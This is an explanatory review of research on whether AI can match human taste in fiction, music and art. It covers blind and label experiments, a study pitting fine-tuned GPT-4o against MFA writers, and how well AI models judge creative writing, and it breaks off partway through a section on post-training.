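# Whether AI can match human taste in music, books, art and games, and where people may keep preferring human work

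## What it means for AI to match human taste, and how it is measured

Generative AI models produce text, music, pictures or three-dimensional objects from a written request, called a prompt. Companies train them on very large collections of existing work, much of it made by people. Writers, musicians, illustrators and game studios now use these models, as do people with no training in any art, and the results circulate alongside purely human work. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have run many experiments on how audiences respond. Some experiments compare AI work with human work, while others vary what researchers tell the audience about a work's provenance, meaning its origin and the evidence for it.

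Works also vary in how much AI contributed to them. A model generates a fully AI-generated song from a prompt, while a person making an AI-assisted song uses AI for only part of it, such as the drum track or a second verse. Experiments are easiest to interpret when they use works made entirely by AI or entirely by people, but much of what people publish is a mix of the two.

### Three claims that people run together

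"AI matches human taste" can mean that AI can make work that people like. It can also mean that AI can judge work as people do, so that a model asked to pick the better of two stories usually picks the one readers would choose. Or it can mean that people do not care who made a work, so that they like a song just as much after learning that a model produced it.

Any one of these can be true without the others. If someone generates a hundred songs with a model and publishes the only good one, the model made a song that people like, but a person supplied the judgement. A model might sort manuscripts well but write dull ones. A reader can prefer the text of an AI story and still want to buy books by people.

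Each question also needs different evidence. To find out whether people like AI work, an experimenter has to hide its source. To find out whether AI can judge work, the experimenter compares the choices of an AI judge (a model asked to score works or choose the better of two) with those of human judges. The AI judge's rate of agreement with readers has to be compared with the rate at which readers agree with one another, because readers disagree and a coin flip would match a reader's choice in half of all pairs. For example, if two readers pick the same story in 65% of pairs (an invented figure), an AI judge that agrees with a reader 65% of the time does as well as another reader would. To find out whether people care who made a work, the experimenter shows them the same work but varies what they are told about its maker.

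### Hiding the source, changing the label, and doing both

In a blind comparison, people judge works without knowing who or what made them. For example, in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), 20 participants read and rated two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. When people choose between two works, the usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons that one kind of work wins. A win rate of 50% means people chose both kinds equally often.

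A win rate depends heavily on which works are compared. Beating a first-year student is a different achievement from beating Moravia, and if an experimenter picks the best of fifty AI stories, the result reflects the experimenter's taste as well as the model's ability. Even in a blind test, participants who know that AI exists will guess at the source. As Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) point out in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, a study that varies only the true source does not control those beliefs. If a reader marks a story down because they suspect AI wrote it, the score reflects both the prose and the suspicion.

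In a label experiment, everyone sees the same work but is randomly told that either a person or an AI made it. Since the work is identical, any average difference between the groups is the label effect. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) added a group that saw no author line. This helps show whether a gap comes from a penalty on AI or a bonus for humans, although the unlabelled group is not a neutral baseline, since many readers presumably assume a human author unless told otherwise. The same design can be used with AI judges, and *The human-authorship halo* (2025) covers attribution bias in both human and AI judges of literary style.

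To test whether AI work and human work themselves differ, an experiment has to vary who made the work as well as the label, because changing the labels on a single set of works tests only the effect of the label. In the first study of *Bot or not*, a preprint on human and ChatGPT stories, 1,498 adults read either a human-written or an AI-generated story. Half were told that a human had written it, and half that ChatGPT had. This made four groups, two of which received false information. Comparing AI stories with human stories under the same label, then averaging over the labels, gives the origin effect, which is the difference due to who actually made the work. Comparing labels on the same story, then averaging over the stories, gives the label effect. Researchers can also use the four groups to check whether a label matters more for one kind of work than for the other.

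The origin effect needs many works on each side. With one story in each category, it is only the difference between two stories.

Mitrevska and colleagues showed people pictures of faces, varying independently whether each picture came from AI and whether it was labelled as AI. They also recorded brain activity and eye movements while people looked, because a rating given afterwards can't show whether a label changed what people saw or what they were willing to say.

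### Ratings, stated prices, real payments and sales

Most experiments ask participants for ratings, such as how much they like a work on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings are cheap to collect and can measure particular qualities like originality or atmosphere. But participants have nothing at stake when they give a rating, so someone who dislikes AI companies can express that with a low score, and someone who notices a prominent label may guess what the experimenter hopes to find and rate accordingly.

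Even among measures that don't involve payment, the format matters. A person may rate two pictures 5 and still prefer one of them, so a forced choice can detect a preference too slight to change a rating. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, ran one experiment in each format because they suspected that this difference explained contradictory findings about AI art.

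Willingness to pay measures preference in money. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, define it as the highest price a consumer would pay, at which buying and not buying are equally good. Surveys can ask people for this price, but people answering a hypothetical question don't have to buy anything and ignore their household budget. Schmidt and Bijmolt call the gap between the stated and real figures hypothetical bias. They express it as the stated figure divided by the real one, so 1.5 means people overstated by half.

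If people overstate what they would pay for any print by half, a real gap of £2 between human and AI prints looks like £3, although the percentage gap is still correct. It is a bigger problem if people overstate only what they would pay for the human print, which they may do because supporting artists makes them look good. A survey would then show a human premium (the extra money or attention people will give a work because they believe a human made it) that buyers would not actually pay.

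Economists have methods that give participants a reason to state honestly what something is worth to them. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, a participant names a maximum price, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. The participant buys at the drawn price only if it is at or below the stated maximum. If the end of a story is worth 30 cents to a reader, her best answer is 30, because her answer decides whether she buys but doesn't affect the price. If she says 20 and the draw is 25, she misses a bargain. If she says 40 and the draw is 35, she overpays. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, used this method with a story that they interrupted halfway, letting readers bid part of a fifty-cent bonus, or minutes of typing work, for the ending.

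A second-price auction follows the same logic, since the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), a plan fixed before the main experiment, sets out such auctions for art prints and for mugs with haiku on them. Groups of four bidders get £12 each and bid on ten items, only one of which counts. Every label is true, so nobody is deceived, but origin and label change together. To address this, the researchers first look for works whose origin people cannot detect, then match each human work with an AI work that attracts a similar hypothetical price when neither is labelled.

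Sales, streams and reviews are the measures with the highest stakes and the least experimental control. A human novelist may outsell an AI title because of fame or advertising, and buyers may not know how either book was written. Dibia (2026) studied Amazon reviews in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* because readers can suspect any book whose provenance can't be verified, and reviews are one of the few places where they voice that suspicion unprompted.

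Economists call what people say they want their stated preference, and what they choose when they have to give something up for it their revealed preference. Revealed preference can mislead too, because a choice depends on what the person believed at the time. Someone who streams an AI song thinking a human made it hasn't shown whether she minds AI songs. Experiments with real payments can also miss some of the reasons people pay for human work. Abel and Johnson note that their participants decided in private, whereas in ordinary life some people might pay extra for human writing partly so that others can see them do it.

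### Expert and lay judges

Expert judges have training in the art, and lay judges are ordinary members of its audience. Studies that use both need to report their results separately, because the combined average may describe neither group. For example, if experts choose the human story 70% of the time and lay readers choose it 30% of the time (invented figures again), a pool with equal numbers of each will choose it 50% of the time. That looks like parity even though the two groups have opposite preferences.

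Expert and lay readers are likely to judge differently. An editor who has read thousands of submissions may dislike an ending that a casual reader finds satisfying. An editor may also recognise machine prose, in which case the comparison is not blind for them. The two groups also affect the market differently, since editors and prize juries control much of what reaches the public, and the public decides what sells. "Lay" is a loose category too. The median participant in Abel and Johnson's online sample read four books a year, while a publisher would care more about people who read forty.

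### A simple model of quality and provenance

A small model helps to connect these measures. Suppose that a listener values a song as follows:

value = quality + (provenance value × believed chance that the song is human-made)

Quality is the value a listener gets from the song itself. Provenance value is the extra value the listener places on a person having made it. The claim that AI can make work people like is about quality, while the claim that people do not care who made it means that provenance value is zero. An AI judge given only the music can at best predict quality.

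In an example with invented numbers, an AI song has quality 10, a human song has quality 9, and provenance value is 3. With labels that the listener trusts, the believed chance that a song is human-made is 0 for the AI song and 1 for the human song. The AI song is worth 10 and the human song is worth 9 + 3 = 12, so the listener prefers the human song. Without labels, in a catalogue that the listener believes is half AI, the believed chance is one half for both songs. The AI song is then worth 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 and the human song is worth 9 + 1.5 = 10.5, so the listener prefers the AI song.

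The listener cares equally about human authorship whether or not songs are labelled. Without labels, though, she can't act on that preference, and she gives the AI song as much goodwill as the human one. The human premium therefore depends on buyers being able to tell whether a person or an AI made the work, and the success of unlabelled AI songs is weak evidence that listeners don't care who made them.

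A two-by-two experiment on this listener would produce four values:

| | She hears that a person made it | She hears that AI made it |
|---|---|---|
| AI song | 13 | 10 |
| Human song | 12 | 9 |

The origin effect is 1 in the AI song's favour, whichever label she hears. The label effect is 3 in favour of the human label, whichever song she hears. An experiment with only true labels would compare 12 with 10 and show the human song ahead by 2, which is the label effect minus the origin effect. It could not separate the two effects without further information, which is why the auction plan involves such careful matching.

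Labels don't have to be perfect to restore the human song's lead. Take the chance listeners give the human song of being human-made, and subtract the chance they give the AI song. The human song wins if this difference, multiplied by the provenance value, exceeds the quality gap. Here the difference has to be more than one third. If imperfect labels leave listeners thinking there is a 70% chance that the human song is human-made and a 30% chance that the AI song is, the human song wins narrowly, 11.1 to 10.9. But if the AI song costs 3 less, and value and price are in the same units, the AI song wins even with perfect labels.

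Whether such signals survive depends partly on incentives. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, describe human authorship as a credence attribute, something buyers cannot reliably establish from the product itself, and argue that any premium for it depends on credible verification. In the example, a seller who passes off the AI song as human raises its value from 10 to 13. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model this temptation more fully. In their model, viewers discount work with an AI label and discount it further when a platform catches its creator hiding the AI use, but the platform's detector makes mistakes. If the seller in the example has an even chance of being exposed, and exposure cuts the song's value to 5, lying is worth 9 on average, less than the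 10 from honesty. If the chance of exposure is only one in ten, lying is worth 12.2.

The model is crude and leaves out some things that matter. It assumes that listeners' beliefs about whether a human made a song don't depend on the song's quality, but *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) proposes that people may treat their own enjoyment as evidence of a human maker. If the better song, which is the AI one, therefore seems 60% likely to be human and the worse one 40%, the AI song's lead without labels grows from 1 to 1.6, because listeners now give it more of the value they attach to human authorship than they give the human song.

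Averages can mislead as well. A mean provenance value of 3 could come from 30% of listeners who value it at 10 and 70% who value it at 0. With perfect labels, the human song would still be worth 12 on average against 10 for the AI song, but 70% of listeners would choose the AI song. A musician could make a living from the other 30%, but a survey that reported only averages would mislead her about her audience.

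AI-assisted work is the hardest to classify because "human-made" is no longer a yes-or-no label. McGurk and Khachaturov suggest asking whether the human contribution is part of what the customer is buying. Someone who pays for a particular singer's voice may not mind an AI-made album cover but may strongly object to an AI-made chorus.

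## AI models against trained writers in blind comparison

Critics often complain that chatbot prose lacks a distinctive voice, which creative-writing programmes try to develop. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared three AI models with 28 writers from leading American programmes. All but one of the writers held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the standard graduate degree for writers in the United States. The writers and the models got the same assignment, to write up to 450 words in the style of a particular author.

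With help from five doctoral students in English literature, the researchers chose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie, Margaret Atwood and Ernest Hemingway. The instructions for imitating each author contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage whose events the new excerpt had to cover. Three writers imitated each author. The writers chose whom to imitate, had no deadline and earned $75 per excerpt.

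The same 28 writers also served as the expert judges, but none judged their own work. The lay judges were 516 college-educated people from Britain and the United States, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. In the blind comparisons of writing quality, judges chose the better of an AI excerpt and a human excerpt. For stylistic fidelity, they also read the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style and voice. The judges made 10,920 judgements, half on each question. Experts made only 1,440 of these, because each pair went to three experts and 19 or 21 lay judges.

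### Prompting and fine-tuning

In the prompting condition, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as released. Each model received the same instructions as the writers and produced one excerpt per author. The researchers paired each of the 150 human excerpts with a model's excerpt, which gave 50 pairs for each model.

In the fine-tuning condition, the researchers further trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors from the list. They bought the ebooks, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. They then trained each copy on one author's descriptions and passages, so that it learned to turn a plain description into that author's prose. To test each copy, they gave it the description of a passage they had kept out of its training and compared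 the version it wrote with all three human imitations of the same author, which gave 90 pairs.

GPT-4o lightly edited the fine-tuned excerpts to correct grammar and awkward or illogical phrases. In rare cases, the researchers generated a new excerpt because the first one had copied the author's words or left out required content.

### From odds ratios to win rates

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, where a value above 1 favours AI over the human writers. The table gives all eight ratios and the AI win rate each one implies.

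| Judges and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: AI win rate | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, stylistic fidelity | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Lay judges, stylistic fidelity | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Lay judges, writing quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the preferences they describe. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an excerpt that wins 75% of its comparisons has odds of 3. Someone who took 8.16 to be the odds of an AI win would conclude that the AI excerpt won 89% of the time. But the statistical analysis counts every judgement twice, once for the AI excerpt (chosen or not) and once for the human excerpt, and the odds ratio divides the AI excerpt's odds by the human excerpt's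 odds. If the AI excerpt wins with probability p, the human excerpt wins with probability 1 − p, so:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

The odds ratio is therefore the square of the ordinary odds, and solving for p gives:

win rate = √(odds ratio) / (1 + √(odds ratio))

The experts' odds ratio of 1.87 has a square root of 1.37, and 1.37 / 2.37 is 58%. The paper separately reports a predicted win rate of 57.8% for the same comparison, and the formula also reproduces its other three figures for fine-tuned text. For prompted text the formula is an approximation, because each odds ratio averages over three models, but the error is small. For example, an odds ratio of 0.13 gives 27%, which matches the average of the three models' win rates on that question (19%, 43% and 19%).

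In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts chose human excerpts over excerpts from prompted AI models a little over 70% of the time, or about two and a half times as often. That is a weaker preference than the "six- to eight-fold preferences" the paper describes.

### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning changed the experts' preferences much more than the lay judges'. GPT-4o gives the clearest comparison because it was the only model the researchers fine-tuned. On writing quality, its win rate rose from 19% to 58% with experts and from 62% to 70% with lay judges. The comparison isn't exact, since the figures for the prompted model, before fine-tuning, cover all 50 authors and those for the fine-tuned model cover 30. The experts' 58% has a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 64%, a clear but modest lead over trained writers and much smaller than the lead on stylistic fidelity.

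How much the experts disliked prompted prose depended on the model. When they judged quality, GPT-4o and Gemini each won 19% of comparisons with trained writers, but Claude won 43%, with an interval of 33% to 54%. Because that interval includes 50%, it is unclear whether the experts thought trained writers were better than the best prompted model, even among models from 2024.

The fine-tuned models' win rates also varied by author. On quality, they ranged from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 92% for Cheryl Strayed, and were above 50% for 28 of the 30 authors. On fidelity, they ranged from 18% for Tony Tulathimutte to 98% for Roxane Gay. These figures mostly reflect lay taste, because lay judges made 63 of the 72 judgements on each question for each author. Each author's model contributed only one excerpt, so a low score may mean that the author is hard to imitate or just that the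 excerpt was poor.

### Clichés, detectors and cost

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the experts changed their minds because fine-tuning removed habits that make AI text recognizable, especially clichés. They had Claude 4.1 Opus list the clichés in each excerpt, kept those that two of the researchers independently confirmed, and calculated the share of words they made up. Excerpts with more clichés tended to get higher scores from Pangram, a commercial AI detector (the correlation was 0.60), and experts tended to reject excerpts with high Pangram scores. The researchers estimated that clichés accounted for 16.4% of the relationship between Pangram scores and expert rejection for prompted text, and 1.3% for fine-tuned text, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

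This only partly supports their explanation. Clichés account for about a sixth of the effect in prompted text, and all three style features they measured account for about a quarter, so most of what the experts disliked remains unexplained. The Pangram scores also add less evidence than they seem to, because nearly all human excerpts scored close to 0 and nearly all prompted ones close to 1. Finding that experts avoided high-scoring excerpts is therefore almost the same as finding that they preferred the human ones.

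The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only one of the 30 fine-tuned ones (3%). GPTZero, another detector, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that general-purpose models have since become about as good as Pangram at recognising AI prose.

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, with a range of $25 to $276. The trained writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, not the planning, selection and editing needed to turn short passages into a novel. The researchers found no relationship between the amount of training text and the win rate, so authors with few books were no safer than prolific ones.

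Chakrabarty and colleagues connect these results to copyright law, where US courts ask whether a use harms the market for the original work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by 13 authors, Judge Chhabria thought it unlikely that AI books would take many sales from well-known authors, because people look for books by those authors. The researchers reply that readers preferred AI imitations of such authors. But the readers in the study chose between two imitations with no names attached, not between a Murakami novel and an imitation of one. In terms of the earlier model of a listener's choice, the study measured quality, while Chhabria's argument was about provenance, so both could be right. The results are more worrying for new writers, who don't yet have a name that readers look for, a concern Chhabria also raised.

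### Majority votes and the writers' reactions

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives different percentages for the same contest. It reports that experts preferred the human excerpt on quality in 82.7% of prompted pairs, and the AI excerpt in 62.2% of fine-tuned pairs. The corresponding figures from individual judgements are 73% and 58%.

The main reason is that Chakrabarty and Dhillon count each pair once and let the majority of its judges decide the winner. Majority voting tends to exaggerate a lead. If each of three judges independently has a 58% chance of choosing the AI excerpt, at least two of them will choose it 62% of the time (0.58³ + 3 × 0.58² × 0.42). The same calculation turns 73% into 82%. Real judges aren't independent, and voting doesn't always widen a lead this much. On the fidelity of prompted text, experts favoured the human excerpt in 71%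 of individual judgements and 72% of votes. The individual figures are a better guide to what a single reader will like.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon used 131 lay judges, five for each pair, and found no significant difference between them and the experts after fine-tuning. A difference did appear with 516 lay judges, so fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the two groups but did not close it.

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers for about an hour each. Each writer first received 15 pairs of excerpts with the judges' reasons. In ten pairs, a judge had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI excerpt to another writer's work. The writers therefore saw only pairs in which the AI excerpt was preferred, and their reactions might have been milder if they had seen the full results.

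Many of the writers were shaken. One, who edits school essays and felt able to recognise AI text, found the fine-tuned excerpts "surprising and frightening". Another wondered what was left in their own work that a model couldn't copy. A third had felt confident about imitating Roxane Gay and now doubted their command of language. The fine-tuned model captured Gay's style better than any other author's, winning 71 of 72 judgements. A teacher expected to start running students' work through AI checkers, although the checkers in this study missed almost every fine-tuned excerpt.

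Some writers questioned their own judgments. One worried that they had rewarded readability over originality. Others pointed out that a model trained on everything an author had written would naturally reproduce the patterns they had praised. One saw little difference between the sameness of AI prose and the sameness MFA programmes encourage.

Several writers placed the value of writing in something other than the finished text. One called writing "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which a person loses by handing it to a machine. Another said that people buy a book expecting another mind behind it, and a third doubted that anyone wants a novel with "AI generated text" on the cover. These writers had just learned that they had lost on quality, so they had an obvious motive to place the value elsewhere. They may still be right, and experiments that label the author as human or AI can test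 whether readers agree.

### Why experts and lay readers disagree

Lay judges preferred GPT-4o's prompted excerpts in 62% of quality comparisons, while experts preferred them in 19%. Both groups read the same pairs, so the difference must come from the judges.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, while experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and what particular images contributed. One lay judge complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. All three experts who read Gemini's imitation of Junot Díaz, whose narrator is blunt and funny about having cheated on his fiancée, rejected it and objected to its heavy metaphors and sentimentality.

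Experts also agreed with one another much more than lay judges did. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when judges always agree, was between 0.41 and 0.67 for experts and between 0.08 and 0.26 for lay judges. The lay judges' 70% for fine-tuned prose is therefore an average across people who often disagreed about particular pairs.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for the sources of such differences in five earlier collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of themes and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories the reader would rate higher, and recorded which features the predictions relied on most. They then grouped the readers by those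 features, without using information about their expertise. This produced one group of mainly lay readers, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, and another of mainly experts, whose choices depended more on variety of themes, sentence rhythm and emotional range.

In the same data, support for AI stories fell steeply as the judges became more expert. Business students preferred the AI text 57.59% of the time, literature students 22.95%, and two groups of literary professionals 13.12% and 2.16%. However, the more expert judges also compared AI text with stronger human writing. The business students compared film synopses from a small model with those of average writers, while the most sceptical experts compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*. Differences in the texts may also partly explain the two groups of readers that Marco and colleagues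 identified, because readers in different collections read different stories. The MFA study avoids this problem by giving both kinds of judge the same pairs. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that experts and lay readers want different things from prose, but it is less certain what those things are.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025) object to relying on lay readers at all. They discuss an experiment in which people preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets, and note that 90.4% of its participants seldom read poetry. They argue that such tests may reward easy reading over depth. That is a good reason not to judge literary merit by lay readers' preferences. Those preferences may still help predict sales, although people who seldom read poetry presumably seldom buy it either. Chakrabarty and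 colleagues treat their lay judges as representative of book buyers, but they selected them for having a degree, a birthplace in Britain or the United States and a good record on Prolific, not for how much they read.

### Imitation, short excerpts and the missing book

The human writers in this contest were imitating another author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon defend the task by noting that writers have always learned through imitation, and that the instructions left the choice of words, rhythm and voice open. They also accept that MFA writers may not be especially good mimics. The fine-tuned models were trained for this task on an author's complete works, while the writers' instructions included 20 passages, so the models' lead on stylistic fidelity is unsurprising. The result on quality is more informative, but it still compares models trained to imitate with people writing in a voice other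 than their own.

The researchers also left the famous authors' own writing out of the blind contest because judges might have recognised it or found it online. The AI imitation of Han Kang beat MFA writers' imitations of her, but this is little evidence of how it would do against her own prose.

Both sides also received the content of the scene in advance, so neither had to invent a plot or characters. Judges rated quality using instructions that listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness but not originality. This may have helped the AI side, since fluency is one of the things language models do best.

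The 450-word limit matters most for predictions about books. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a short excerpt isolates the voice and quality that a writer has to sustain in a longer work. But a reader may enjoy a voice for a page and tire of it over 300, and a novel also depends on structure, on characters who change and on details that matter much later. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say their results support no conclusions about long texts. They expect people to assemble longer works from model output, which is plausible because 100,000 words cost about $3 once a model has been fine-tuned. At that price, a person could make an AI-assisted book by generating dozens of versions of every scene and keeping the best.

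### Newer models and longer fiction

The three models in the study date from 2024, and their makers have since released much more capable ones, so the prompted win rates probably understate how well current models would do. Fiction may not have improved as much as other abilities, however, because newer models still have recognisable habits. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, two 2026 models correctly named the company behind 98% of stories and articles generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Experts who dislike the usual style of AI prose may still find much of it in newer models' writing.

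Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published a more recent blind test, a quiz in *The New York Times*, on March 9, 2026. Readers chose one short passage from each of five pairs. The human passages came from writers such as Cormac McCarthy, Ursula Le Guin and Carl Sagan, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* Chakrabarty and colleagues report in a later version of their paper that more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI text.

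The quiz avoids two weaknesses of the MFA study, since its human passages came from admired authors writing in their own voices and the AI did not have to imitate anyone's style. But it has other weaknesses. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude selected the human passages before writing its own versions, that some of the selections were not especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would recognise one of them immediately. The AI versions also began from a human writer's idea. With 86,000 readers, the 54% is precise, but it applies only to those five pairs. It is still close to the 57% that lay judges gave prompted text in the MFA study.

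The main gap is again the lack of evidence on longer works. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and statistics, noted that the quiz passages were too short to need sustained coherence and guessed that longer ones would still favour human writers. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a storytelling tool developed with writers, partly supports that guess. It reviews earlier research in which people found unedited AI stories inferior to human ones and complained of repetition, clichés, missing subtext and predictable endings. Much of that research used models from 2023 and 2024, and the paper adds that newer models are improving. For short passages, lay readers now seem to like AI prose at least as much as skilled human prose, and fine-tuning can lead experts to favour it too. It is still unclear how a whole novel from a 2026 model would compare with a good human one.

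*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) finds that people already use AI models to generate a great deal of fiction. They know that AI wrote the stories, and they can ask for the characters and events they want. A blind comparison would miss much of that appeal, because a story written to one person's request may bore other readers.

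## AI models as judges of creative writing

If AI could pick the best of a model's many drafts as well as a good editor could, writing and selection could both run without a person. Developers already use models to score other models' writing, in public rankings and during training, so an AI judge's preferences can affect how later models write.

### How AI judges and reward models work

Researchers use a general-purpose model as a judge by giving it two texts, labelled A and B, and a question such as "Which story is better?" They can read its answer or compare the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as the next word. Many models are biased towards either the first or the second text, so careful researchers show each pair in both orders.

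A reward model is one that developers train to predict human preferences. They collect pairs of texts, record which text people chose, and adjust the model until the chosen texts tend to score higher. The standard kind gives each text a single score, r, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance that a person chooses A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A standard reward model scores each text, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer one text to the other. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring text 73%. A generative reward model writes an assessment before it decides. When developers train a writing model with a reward model, the reward model scores the writing model's texts, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of text more likely.

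When people choose between pairs of texts, researchers usually measure a model's accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the text people preferred. Random guessing would get 50%. When people rate texts, researchers use a rank correlation, which is 1 when the model and people put the texts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. One version, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs that the model and people order the same way minus the share they order differently. Without ties, a tau of 0.3 means they agree on 65% of pairs.

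### WritingPreferenceBench and newer models

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, a test first released in October 2025. Twenty models wrote texts in 51 categories, including poems, science fiction, speeches and product manuals. The researchers removed texts with serious errors. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3. The researchers kept pairs of similar length in which the scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

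Fourteen general models averaged 53.9%, and seven reward models averaged 58.2%. The best reward model reached 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues conclude that general models barely beat chance, but individual models varied widely. Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% in English and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. With 1,200 pairs, the Doubao and Gemini scores are far too high to be luck.

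They also attribute the best score to reasoning before judging. The evidence for this comes mostly from one model, since the other two generative reward models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English. Later results conflict. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a generative reward model for stories scored 68.3% and a standard one 54.1%. In *RMGAP* (2026), a standard reward model scored 67.7% on writing and a generative one 62.4%.

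The human labels are also noisier than the rules suggest. The agreement rule removes few pairs, because at least two of three annotators will always prefer the same text unless someone scores a tie. Another panel might have reversed the label on some of the pairs counted as model errors.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on 263 of these pairs, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. If a judge picks a different piece when the order is reversed, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so that pair counts as 50%. The last column excludes these pairs and shows accuracy only where the judge was consistent.

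| AI judge | Accuracy | Pairs where order changed the choice | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 21% | 68% |

DeepSeek scored low largely because its choices often depended on the order in which it saw the two texts. When it made the same choice in both orders, it agreed with the annotators 72% of the time, but this covers only about 100 pairs, which may have been the easy ones. GPT-5.2 did poorly even on the pairs where its choice stayed the same. The newer models did no better overall than the best models in the original test.

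Stronger models have come out since. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas correlated with experts' scores at 0.59, while the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. Stronger models also agreed more with the experts. Research ideas differ from fiction, so this is only a weak reason to expect the newest models to judge stories better than earlier ones.

WritingPreferenceBench also contains no human writing. This may matter a lot, because *StoryAlign* (2026) reports an automatic scoring method that was 94% accurate on pairs of AI stories but 54% accurate on pairs with one human and one AI story.

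Some evidence suggests that models recognise large differences in quality. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, had DeepSeek R1 sort 30 texts into six levels, from celebrated novels to anonymous forum posts. It placed 80% correctly, but the levels were also different genres, so it could place a news report just by recognising it as one. In a more informative second experiment, Moëll took five literary passages and simplified their sentence structure, removed their imagery or made their voice generic, among other changes. Simpler vocabulary lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points out of 10, simpler structure by 2.8, and the changes combined by 5.6.

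### What training does to a model's writing and judging

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. It also makes the model's writing more conventional. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* whether it teaches the model to prefer conventional writing too. If so, an AI judge might not rate a model higher for learning to write more originally.

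The study used two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. In both families, the base model is first trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained on ranked pairs of answers (direct preference optimization). OLMo-2 has a further stage of training on tasks with checkable answers. Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts.

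To measure predictability, the researchers used another model to calculate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in a story, given the text before it. A story's surprise score is the average of −log(probability), so a lower score means more predictable writing. Zephyr's stories scored 2.105 before supervised fine-tuning and 1.581 after it, as measured with OLMo-2's base model. That is equivalent to a drop from about eight equally likely next tokens to about five (the exponentials of the two scores). OLMo-2's stories, measured with Zephyr's base model, became 7% to 9% less surprising.

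Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them the start of a sentence naming the better story and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word. They fitted this equation:

chance of choosing X = a + b × (surprise of X − surprise of Y) + c × (difference in log length)

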